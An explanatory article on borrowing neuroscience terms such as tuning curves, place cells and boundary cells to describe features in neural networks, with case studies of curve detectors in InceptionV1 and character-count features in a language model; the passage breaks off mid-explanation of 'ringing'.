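# Place cells, tuning curves and ring attractors: neuroscience terms for features in neural networks

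## Tuning curves, place cells and network features

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network compute. They usually give each part a short label for what activates it, such as "legal text" or "city names". These labels work well for things that are either present or absent, but less well for quantities. For example, a language model writing text with a fixed line length has to track how many characters are already on the current line. If one part of the model is active at 40 characters and inactive at 10, the label "character count" leaves out which counts activate it.

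Some interpretability researchers have borrowed terms that neuroscientists have used for decades, such as tuning curves, place cells and boundary cells. For circular quantities, they also use the term ring attractors, which are recurrent networks that hold an angle in a ring of stable states. Some of these terms imply more than others. Saying that a unit has a tuning curve means little more than that someone has plotted its average response, whereas calling a circuit a ring attractor is a claim about its wiring and about what it does when its input stops.

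### Measuring a tuning curve

A tuning curve is the average response of a cell plotted against the value of one quantity. Inman (2006), in *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli*, describes a standard case in which an experimenter flashes stripes before a cat's eyes while recording from neurons in its brain. Vertical stripes activate one group of neurons, horizontal stripes another, and diagonal stripes activate both at an intermediate level. Rotating the stripes in steps and recording at each angle gives a neuron's tuning curve, which is typically bell-shaped with a peak at some angle.

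Neurons are noisy. The same neuron fires a different number of spikes (the electrical pulses neurons use to signal) when the same stripes are shown again, so the experimenter shows each angle many times and takes the mean. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, point out that tuning curves have provided a first description of virtually every sensory system, including the neurons crickets use to detect wind.

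A Gaussian describes many bell-shaped curves well enough:

f(x) = h · exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²)

Here m is the preferred value, where the curve peaks; s is the standard deviation, which sets the width; and h is the height, the response at the peak. Some researchers instead give the width as the distance between the two points where the response is half its maximum, as in *Sensory-memory interactions via modular structure explain errors in visual working memory*. For a Gaussian, that distance is about 2.35 times s. The cell's receptive field is the range of values to which it responds.

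"Preferred value" is a loose term. According to *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, it encourages people to link a neuron with the stimulus that drives it hardest, when the neuron's response may carry more information about another value. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists several factors that can shift the curve's height, peak and width, including the contrast of the stimulus, what the animal saw just before, and the animal's own movements. A neuron can also show a clean curve over a quantity that has no effect on it, if that quantity happened to vary during the recording with one that does.

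### Reading a value from several units

A single unit's response is a poor measure of the value that produced it, because two values on opposite sides of the tuning curve's peak can produce the same response. For example, a unit whose tuning curve has its peak at 45, a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 responds at about 0.96 to both 42 and 48.

Now add two more units of the same shape, with peaks at 30 and 60.

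| Preferred value of the unit | Response at 42 | Response at 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The responses of the two outer units distinguish 42 from 48. We can estimate the value by averaging the three units' preferred values, weighting each by its unit's response. At 42 this gives (0.49 × 30 + 0.96 × 45 + 0.20 × 60) / (0.49 + 0.96 + 0.20), or about 42.4. At 48 it gives about 47.6. This is a population code, in which the joint activity of many units with overlapping tuning curves represents the value.

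The estimate is slightly off, and the error grows towards the ends of the range. At a true value of 30, the weighted mean comes out near 34 because there is no unit below 30 to balance the ones above. A better decoder would compare the three responses with what the curves predict for every possible value and pick the best match. The weighted mean does have the advantage that halving all three responses doesn't change it, because the common factor cancels.

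The width of the curves has to fit their spacing. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, every value between about 39 and 51 would be decoded as 45, because the outer units would barely respond there. Very broad curves also work poorly, because the response hardly changes from one value to the next. This trade-off, which *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* describes for a single neuron, helps explain why sensory systems often cover one quantity with many different curves.

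Angles need a different kind of average, because the plain mean of 350° and 10° is 180°, which is the opposite direction. The usual remedy is the population vector. Each unit gets an arrow that points in its preferred direction and is as long as its response, and the direction of the arrows' sum serves as the average. In most situations this extracts less information than the best linear decoder, according to *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, but it is simple and neuroscientists have used it widely.

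The usual explanation for why a brain spreads one quantity over many cells is that single cells are noisy. Butts and Goldman describe neurons in the visual cortex with Poisson statistics, under which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. A neuron that fires 4 spikes on average then has a standard deviation of 2, half its mean, while one that fires 100 has a standard deviation of 10, a tenth of its mean. An animal that must act quickly cannot wait for 100 spikes from one cell, but it can reduce the relative noise in the same way by pooling several cells, as long as their errors are independent. In the example above, if noise raises the first unit's response by 0.1 when the true value is 42, an estimate from that unit alone, given that the value is above 30, would be off by about 1.7, while the weighted mean would shift by only 0.7.

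Fisher information puts a number on how precisely a group of units pins down a value. For units with independent Gaussian noise, *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, a study of the visual cortex of macaques, gives it as

I(x) = Σ fᵢ′(x)² / σᵢ²(x)

where fᵢ′(x) is the slope of the tuning curve of unit i at x, and σᵢ²(x) is the variance of its noise there. Each unit contributes its squared slope divided by its noise variance, and the contributions add up. The sum sets a floor under the error: no unbiased decoder can achieve a variance below 1/I, which is why *Understanding multivariate brain activity* treats it as a measure of how accurate a population code is.

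If the noise in each of the three units has a standard deviation of 0.1, then at the value 42 the unit at 30 contributes about 0.34 to the Fisher information, the unit at 60 about 0.13 and the unit at 45 about 0.08. The unit at 45 has by far the strongest response but contributes the least, because its curve is almost flat near the top, where 42 lies. The total is about 0.55, so even the best unbiased decoder would typically miss by about 1.35. Using four copies of every unit, each with independent noise, would quadruple the information and halve the error.

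The slope of a tuning curve matters less as noise grows. Butts and Goldman computed which stimulus a typical bell-shaped neuron encodes best, using a measure of how much a response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. With low noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37° to either side of the peak, close to the steepest part of the curve. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak. An observer needs a steep curve to tell neighbouring values apart, but when noise is high, the observer can do little more than tell a strong response from the background. They found the same switch in the cricket, which has four wind-sensitive neurons with peaks 90° apart. The switch came at three times the measured noise for one neuron by itself, and at five times when they counted only what that neuron added to the other three.

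Shared noise can also limit the benefit of adding cells. If the cells' activity drifts up and down together, adding more of them may add noise as fast as it adds signal. Whether it does depends on the direction of the shared noise relative to the signal, as *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* explains.

### Place cells and boundary cells

By 1971 researchers knew that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, did badly in mazes and failed to react to drastic changes in their surroundings. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) looked for the reason in the activity of single cells. They fixed fine electrodes to the skulls of 23 rats and recorded 76 units while the rats walked, ate, groomed and slept on a raised platform of 24 by 36 centimetres. The platform had a white curtain on three sides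 and a view of the laboratory on the fourth.

Most of these units showed no link to place. Twenty-one tracked the animal's movements, 14 tracked its arousal or attention, and two were related to what the rat expected. For another 31, the experimenters either found nothing that drove the unit or could not interpret its responses. The remaining eight responded only, or most strongly, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and faced in a particular direction.

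The clearest of the eight cells fired only when the rat pointed in certain directions and an experimenter was also holding it lightly but firmly by the shoulder and upper arm. Turning off the lights stopped the response, so the rat had to see where it was, but O'Keefe and Dostrovsky could not find any single thing in view that accounted for it. For many of the eight, they tried to identify the cues by rotating the platform, switching off fans and blocking part of the view, without much success. They suspected that each cell relied on several cues and could do without any one of them, but said they had not proved this.

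From this they proposed that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a map of space. They also suggested that cells for one position and heading, together with a signal that the animal was moving, would activate the cells for the next position, so the map would update slightly before the senses registered the move. The eight cells were rather weak evidence for the map, and the proposed mechanism was a conjecture about wiring that recordings of single cells could not test.

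O'Keefe and Dostrovsky did not yet use the name "place cell". Neuroscientists now use it for neurons in the hippocampus that are typically active when the animal is in one area of its environment, called the cell's place field (*What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?*). To find the field, they plot what is in effect a two-dimensional tuning curve. They divide the floor into small squares, count the spikes in each square, divide by the time the animal spent there and smooth the result. Without the division, a cell could appear to prefer a corner only because the rat spent more time there. The example cell in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* reaches 8.3 spikes a second in a small area on the west side of the enclosure and is inactive elsewhere.

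Boundary cells were predicted before they were found. When experimenters changed the size or shape of a box, place fields tended to stay in corresponding spots, such as near the same corner. O'Keefe, Burgess and their colleagues explained this with a model in which place cells receive input from cells that respond to a wall at a certain distance and in a certain direction. Lever and colleagues later found such cells in the subiculum, a region of the hippocampal formation. Lever (2026) recounts the discovery, partly from memory, in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*.

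In a box that never changes, a cell that fires along the north wall could be responding to the wall or to that strip of floor. Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014), in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, separated the two possibilities by placing a new barrier inside the box. A boundary cell should gain a second firing field beside the barrier, while a cell tied to a patch of floor should fire as before. Most of the cells with fields near the perimeter gained a second field, as the model predicted, and Stewart and colleagues then used this repetition as their working test for a boundary cell. The cells also typically responded to a sheer drop much as they did to a wall, which suggests that they respond to the edge of the space an animal can walk in rather than to the sight of something upright.

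Usage varies a little between laboratories. According to *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields*, border cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex fire when the animal is very near a boundary, whereas boundary vector cells in the subiculum can have firing fields farther away. Here, "boundary cell" means either type.

### Features in a language model

Most of the networks that researchers have described with these terms are transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

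Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a "query" from that token's vector and compares it with "keys" computed from the vectors of that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's token into the current one. The rest of the layer processes each token separately.

Single numbers in the residual stream rarely mean much by themselves, and many researchers assume instead that meaning lies in directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream vector is a sum of several directions, each standing for one concept, and that a simple linear calculation can recover how much of each is present. A feature is a direction of this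 kind that is active on a recognisable kind of input.

A model does not come with a list of its features. The most common tool for producing such a list is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the form that Bhalla and colleagues define, it takes an activation vector x and computes a list of feature activations

z = ReLU(xW)

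where W is a learned matrix and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the vector as zD. D is the dictionary, and each of its rows is a direction of length one. Training adjusts W and D so as to make the squared difference between x and zD small, while limiting how many features are active at once. The dictionary has more rows than the vector has entries; in a synthetic test Bhalla and colleagues used 512 rows for vectors of 128 numbers, with about four features active at a time. The hope is that if the autoencoder may use only a few rows for any input, each row will settle on something that a person can recognise. A crosscoder is a version that spans several layers of the model.

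Once a researcher has found a feature, its tuning curve for a given quantity is easy to measure. The researcher runs the model on a lot of text, records the quantity's value at every token, and averages the feature's activation over all the tokens that share a value. A study of how a language model breaks lines did this for the number of characters since the last line break, and compared the resulting bell-shaped curves to those of place cells.

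But a neuron is a physical cell, so two laboratories that record from it are recording from the same thing. A feature is a direction found by a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start may change some of the directions even though the model has not changed. Bhalla and colleagues include this instability among the documented problems of the method, and suggest that different dictionaries can be equally valid ways of dividing up the same curved structure. A statement such as "the model has ten cells for line position" is therefore less well supported than a similar statement about cells in a rat.

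Neural networks also differ from brains in why their responses vary. Butts and Goldman name several causes of variable responses in neurons, including intrinsic noise and aspects of the stimulus that the tuning curve does not plot. A trained network has practically no intrinsic noise, since the same text and weights produce the same activations, apart from rounding. Its responses vary mostly because of what the curve leaves out. For example, two tokens can both be 42 characters into a line and differ in everything else. The standard reason for population codes in brains, that unreliable cells do better in groups, therefore does not directly apply to networks. If a network has a set of overlapping bell-shaped curves, there is probably another explanation.

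### Three questions for each case

Someone who calls a feature a place cell could mean several things by it, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the feature is active over a limited range of some quantity, as a place cell is active over a limited area. A tuning curve is the right evidence for this, preferably together with a control like the barrier in the rat's box, to rule out that the feature is responding to a different quantity correlated with the intended one.

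A stronger claim is that several features with overlapping tuning curves jointly encode the value, so that it can be decoded from the group, much as in the example with peaks at 30, 45 and 60. If a researcher can decode the value this way, the information is present in the features, but this doesn't show that later layers of the network decode it the same way or use it at all.

The strongest claim is that the network produces and uses the response by the same mechanism as the brain. Tuning curves provide very little evidence about this. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading model of place cells and head-direction cells as a recurrent population whose bump of activity stays in place after the input disappears, but a layer without any recurrent connections could show the same bell-shaped curves.

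The case for asking the three questions separately comes from the philosophy of science. In 1963 Mary Hesse divided every analogy into a positive, a negative and a neutral part, terms that go back to Keynes in 1921. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* retells it, compares gas molecules with billiard balls. The positive part includes mass, which both have, and the negative part includes colour, which molecules lack. The neutral part contains the properties nobody has yet sorted, and it is the useful part for research because it suggests what to test next. For a feature with a bell-shaped tuning curve, the curve belongs to the positive part and the absence of noisy spikes to the negative. How the network produces the curve belongs to the neutral part until someone investigates it.

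Hesse also set a condition for moving a property from the neutral part of an analogy to the positive part by argument alone. In the system one already understands, the shared properties must be causally connected to the property one wants to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) considers this too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve resemblances between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted from them that pointed metal would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link, but his argument was still a good reason to do the experiment. The difficulty with tuning curves is different because recurrent wiring in the brain may well cause bell-shaped responses, but other arrangements can produce the same responses.

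Similar arguments from analogy have led to false conclusions before. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, recalls that heat flows from hotter regions to colder ones much as a fluid would, and that physicists who followed this resemblance concluded that heat was a conserved substance. They described the flow correctly, but their conclusion was false, because heat converts into work, as Joule and others showed by the middle of the nineteenth century. Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each inference needs support from a fact about the system the conclusion is about. For a claim about mechanism in a language model, that fact has to come from the model's weights or from experiments on its activations.

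## Curve detectors in an image network

Interpretability researchers plotted tuning curves for image networks before they did so for language models. The best-studied case is a group of ten units in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured how these units respond to curved lines at different angles. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explained how the network's weights produce those responses.

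InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each of its units, which the papers call neurons, has a small grid of weights. The network applies the same grid at every position in the image, so a unit has one activation per position. Each activation is a weighted sum of nearby activations in the layer below, with negative results set to zero. The ten curve detectors are in layer 3b, the last of the network's five early layers, and respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

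### Tuning to angle

In the first experiment, Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated one curve detector, rotated them in steps, and recorded the responses of the whole family at each step. Each neuron's response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred angle. As one neuron's response faded, the next one's rose, and the ten together covered the full circle.

Photographs don't come labelled with the angle and radius of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew their own curves and varied both. These experiments followed earlier ones on curve-detecting neurons in animals. The best of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images.

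The tuning curves vary in width. In photographs, a neuron's response is close to zero for curves about 45° away from its preferred angle. Curves further away push the response well below zero before the network sets negative values to zero. In the drawings, a neuron responded to a wider range of angles for tight curves than for shallow ones, because a tight curve contains more directions. If ten neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36° apart, so with a cut-off at 45° any curve would activate two or three of them, which is the sort of overlap a population code requires. The real spacing is less regular, with two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones opposite. Other neurons that respond to curves at two very different angles help to fill the gaps.

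Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 379, one of the ten, showed clocks, so the neurons might be responding to something that often appears with curves rather than to the curves themselves. But they also responded to drawings of bare curves, whether or not the shapes had colour or a filled interior, which rules out clocks as the explanation.

It was harder to rule out that the neurons respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues replaced the curves with two straight lines meeting at a corner. The neurons responded partially when either line matched the direction of the preferred curve at some point, and more strongly when the whole corner resembled the curve. The response grew as they rounded off the corner. The neurons therefore respond to some shapes that aren't curves, but less strongly the less those shapes resemble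 one.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but curves and imperfect curves together account for only 55% of the neuron's average output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that falsely activate the neuron. They found faint curves in many of the images labelled "unrelated", but the labels alone don't rule out a minor second role for the neuron.

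A neuron can also be more fragile than its smooth tuning curve suggests. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

### Reading the weights

These measurements don't show how a neuron comes to prefer a particular curve. It could add up evidence for short pieces of the curve, or respond broadly to many shapes, with competition from its neighbours narrowing the response. Either could produce the same bell-shaped plot. But in an artificial network, researchers can inspect every connection and its strength.

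Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for the curve detectors. The layer just below, 3a, contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors. The weights from one of these simpler curve detectors to a full detector with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid. The positive weights lie along an arc in the shape of the preferred curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or close to zero. The full detector therefore receives a positive contribution from each point on the arc where a short piece of curve runs in the right direction. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc.

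This explains several of the measurements. A complete curve activates the simpler detectors along the whole arc and produces a large sum, while a straight line or a corner matches only part of the arc. The negative weights probably also explain why curve detectors in the two layers before 3b respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in 3b do not respond to them.

This reading is approximate because the network computes the connection in two steps, with a ReLU in between, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU. They also don't understand what many small weights do.

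The weights of the different curve detectors are also rotated versions of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with a definition from group theory:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is a patch of the image, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' responses to it, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn. On the left, someone rotates the patch and then measures the responses. On the right, they measure first and then move each response one place along the list. If the results agree, the detectors are equivariant under rotation, and for the curve detectors this holds approximately. The corresponding condition on the weights is

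W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the weight from detector a to detector b, and T replaces each detector with its rotated counterpart. In other words, a weight depends on the angle between two detectors and not on where either of them points. The five-by-five grids turn as well. Olah and colleagues show this most clearly for four detectors at right angles to each other, which they chose because their weights are unusually clean, and they warn that some neurons in a family may be wired slightly differently.

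They also used the pattern to predict that, if the network really does organise early vision into rotated families, a network that has to use such families should learn similar ones. They trained a model in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it still learned a family of curve detectors and several other families they had found in InceptionV1.

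The most direct test of this account was to build the curve detectors from scratch. The researchers set all the weights of a small network by hand, without training, using only their understanding of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* shows that the hand-built neurons approximated the learned ones on drawn curves across a range of angles and radii.

The design of the hand-made version came from the original network's weights, and the matching tuning curves show that this design is enough to produce the tuning. Without that link to the weights, the match would not prove much. If the small weights that nobody understood had been essential to the tuning, the hand-made version should have failed to reproduce it. The hand-made version was not robust to changes in colour and texture, so the account explains the tuning to angle and radius better than it explains how the real detectors work on photographs.

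Researchers can also follow the connections forward to see which features use the curve detectors. In the next layer, these include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle detector combines curve detectors for all the different angles, each at its proper place around a ring, and responds however the image is turned. It uses the curves as parts of a larger shape, so each curve's angle matters only in relation to its position. It does not estimate a curve's angle, as a researcher could by computing a population vector from the ten detectors' responses.

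### Later work on the same network

Similar curve detectors appear in other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, though Olah and colleagues call their evidence for this anecdotal. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applied much the same methods to a second family of neurons in InceptionV1, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These studies took a lot of manual work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Researchers have since automated part of the process. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that removes the least important connections to each of AlexNet's category outputs. Keeping a median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score on the study's measure. Researchers still have to work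 out what the remaining circuit computes.

Many researchers stopped treating single neurons as the natural unit of analysis. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and cats' legs, but also to the fronts of cars, which have no obvious connection to cats. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

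Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore applied a sparse autoencoder to layer 3b and tested its features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others filled several of the gaps in the circle by responding to curves at angles that no single neuron covered. One of the neurons that respond to two different curves consisted mainly of three features: one for each curve, and one that responded to both. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was at least partly an artefact of the training. The figure of ten curve detectors therefore counts only neurons, and the number of curve features is larger but depends on the autoencoder.

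With enough of these features around the circle, they can be thought of as points on a continuous loop. Gorton (2024) cites evidence in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* that the curve features form a feature manifold. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) show in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that ripples appear when a network fits many distinguishable points on a circle into a few dimensions, so the loop of curve features would probably ripple rather than form a flat circle.

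In the same paper, Gorton trained a crosscoder on the network's responses to 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images, rather than on responses from several layers, as is usual. The crosscoder sorted features into families such as curves and lines without anyone picking them out by eye. It also recovered a basic difference between the two, which is that a line feature matches itself again after half a turn, while a curve feature does so only after a full turn.

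### Comparison with the visual cortex

The orientation-tuned cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the cat's primary visual cortex in 1959 respond to bars and edges. A bar, unlike a curve, looks the same after half a turn, so the closest counterparts of these cells in InceptionV1 are its line detectors. Neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals before anyone described them in networks. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve. There is weak evidence of a similar preference in the brain, because a search for the images that best drive a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex produced a circular shape with lines protruding from it.

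The proposed wiring is also similar. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a cell becomes selective for an orientation by adding up the input from cells whose receptive fields lie in a row. InceptionV1's curve detectors add up their input in much the same way, but along an arc. Hubel and Wiesel had to infer their arrangement from recordings, however, and neuroscientists have argued for decades about how much of the tuning comes from such input rather than from connections between cortical cells.

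That argument doesn't apply to InceptionV1 because the network has no recurrent connections. Activity passes through the layers once, from the image to the category, and neurons in the same layer don't affect each other. The inhibition from opposite-facing curves comes entirely from the layer below. The network also has no spikes, and its responses don't change over time, so a curve detector cannot adapt to a curve it has just processed or keep representing an angle after the image is removed.

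The network also reuses one set of weights across the whole image, while a brain needs separate cells for each part of the visual field. Olah and colleagues estimate that where the network has one neuron for a feature, a brain has tens of thousands of copies, and they consider this one of the main reasons vision is easier to study in networks.

Some neuroscientists now try to do something similar with real neurons by building a model of each one. According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work*, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton took a 60-million-parameter network that predicts how visual neurons respond to images, and compressed it to about 10,000 parameters per neuron. Researchers can read a model that small much as Cammarata and colleagues read InceptionV1. But its weights describe a network that imitates the neuron's responses,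 and the neuron's own wiring could be different.

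## Character-count features described as place cells

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a group of features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to place cells. These features respond to the number of characters since the last line break. The count matters in documents with a maximum line length, such as source code, emails and court rulings, where the correct next token after a full line is a line break.

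A language model receives text as a list of integers, one per token. The integers don't give the tokens' lengths, so the model can't see how much space is left on a line the way a person can. One example prompt is a short text about engineers choosing a chemical element, with lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would take the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. To choose correctly in both cases, the model needs the character count, the line width and the length of the next word. The comparison with place cells is about the character count.

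### Ten tuning curves

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, so that no line was longer than a set width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

The features came from a crosscoder with a dictionary of 10 million features. Two that were active on the word "called" in the aluminum prompt seemed to respond to different character counts, one to about 35 to 55 and the other to about 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers measured every feature's tuning curve over the character count. Ten features in the model's early layers had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count. Together they cover the range up to 150 characters, with two or three active for most counts. T-Tech's *Chasing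 the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar hill-shaped curves in several open models.

The different line widths help rule out some quantities that correlate with the count. At a count of 40, a line has 10 characters left if its width is 50, but 110 if its width is 150. A feature active at 40 in both cases is not tracking the space left or the fraction of the line used. This control works much like the extra barrier in the rat's box.

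A feature that tracks the number of characters is hard to distinguish from one that tracks the number of tokens. The average token is about 4.5 characters long, so the number of tokens since the line break predicts the character count fairly well at any line width. The weights provide better evidence that the model counts characters, because the attention heads that produce the count also correct for whether recent tokens were longer or shorter than average.

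Some of the features depend on line width as well as character count. Gurnee and colleagues show three that are active between about 20 and 45 characters. One responds at every line width, another mostly in texts with long lines, and the third mostly when the line is nearly full.

### How far the place-cell comparison goes

Gurnee and colleagues call the ten features "quite analogous" to place cells and to the curve detectors in image networks. In each case, separate units represent a continuous quantity, and each unit is active over one range of values. They later specify that they mean place cells on a one-dimensional track, and add that the analogies "are not perfect". They also note that some properties of the features come from the constraints of the residual stream, which brains don't have.

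Neuroscientists have recorded many place cells on such tracks. *Asymmetry of the temporal code for space by hippocampal place cells* analysed 1,071 place fields from 689 cells in three rats that ran back and forth along a straight track. In this setting, a place field is a stretch of the track, and the cell's tuning curve looks much like those of the count features. The evidence is good for the most modest of the three claims, that the features respond over a limited range as place cells do.

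But a place cell's response includes the timing of its spikes as well as their rate. As a rat crosses a place field, the cell's spikes shift steadily within each cycle of the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus, so their timing indicates how far through the field the rat is. This could distinguish two positions on opposite sides of the peak even if the firing rate is the same at both. A count feature has a single activation per token, with no timing, so only the neighbouring features can resolve the same ambiguity.

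A rat can also run back through the same places, whereas a character count only rises until the next line break resets it. In this respect, the count features may be closer to time cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active at a particular moment after some event. The line break would correspond to the event, and the number of characters since then to elapsed time.

### Four descriptions of the same code

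Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in four ways, each of which gives a different method for reading it.

The ten features are one description. The count at a given token is then a list of ten activations, most of them zero.

Another description uses a subspace, a small set of dimensions within the residual stream. The researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 mean vectors. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. Two tokens have similar counts if their vectors are close together in these six dimensions.

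In the third description, the 150 mean vectors form a single twisting curve inside this subspace. The first three components show something like a helix, and the next three a more complicated twist. The nearest point on the curve gives the count at a token. This curve is a feature manifold, and the ten features tile it. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the mean vectors from the ten features alone, the result followed the curve closely, like a smooth curve interpolated between ten points, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

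The last description uses probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes together, each giving the probability of one possible count. After layer 1, the probes had a root mean square error of 5 characters. Six components accounted for 82% of the variance in the probes' weights.

A linear probe, which predicts the count as one weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count after layer 1 (R² = 0.985). If the counts were spread evenly between 1 and 150, its typical error would be about 5 characters, as good as that of the 150 probes. This accuracy does not by itself show that the model stores the count along a straight line, as a single quantity that grows with each character.

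But a linear probe can also succeed on a population code. Suppose one feature peaks at 40 and the next at 50, and their activations add up to one at every count in between. At 43, the activations might be 0.7 and 0.3. Multiplying each activation by the count where its feature peaks, then adding the results, gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43. This is a weighted sum of activations, which is what a linear probe computes. The high R² therefore shows that the information is present, but not how the model arranges it.

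The curve's twisting shape also calls for caution, because PCA can produce wave-like components from simple bumps. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows this with a toy example in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped response, shifted slightly in time. PCA finds the bump itself and further components that resemble its derivatives, although nothing in the example oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn more generally, in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, that intuitive readings of PCA results can mislead. A helix-like curve is roughly what one would expect from any set of overlapping tuning curves along a line, so it adds little to the evidence from the tuning curves themselves. The finding that six dimensions are enough to hold the count is more informative.

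### Changing the count inside the model

All four descriptions could be accurate even if the rest of the model ignored the count. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first removed the count subspace from one early layer by setting the activations in those dimensions to zero. For comparison, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break.

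A subspace found with PCA can also contain other features, so removing it could damage more than the intended quantity. The researchers think this is less of a problem here because the count is active on so many tokens, which leaves little room for other features to share its dimensions.

In a more precise experiment, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. They replaced each activation vector a with

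a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the mean vector for the true count of 42, and μ_c is the mean vector for some other count c. They did this in three adjacent early layers for the word "called". They also changed the word before it, "also", to a count six characters lower, so that the two counts stayed consistent.

In the unaltered prompt, the model gives the line break a probability of 0.79. If the model uses the character count, substituting a low enough value should make "aluminum" seem to fit and the line break less likely. Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of values and found that changing only the six-dimensional part of the vectors was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

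This experiment is much stronger evidence than tuning curves or successful probes because it shows that the model uses the count in this subspace to decide when to break a line. However, it moved the whole vector from one point on the curve to another rather than changing the ten features one at a time. A researcher who described the same six dimensions with eight or twenty features would have predicted the same result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ten features are the subspace's natural units.

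### Ringing

The directions of the ten features are related in a way that place cells are not. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Gurnee and colleagues found that features for neighbouring counts have a high similarity, but as the counts move apart, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again, instead of levelling off near zero. They call this pattern ringing, and it also appears in the mean vectors and the weights of the 150 probes.

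A small example shows where it comes from. Suppose that a quantity lies on a circle, so that it has no end points, and that a network has only five dimensions for it. The network could represent an angle θ with a constant and two frequencies:

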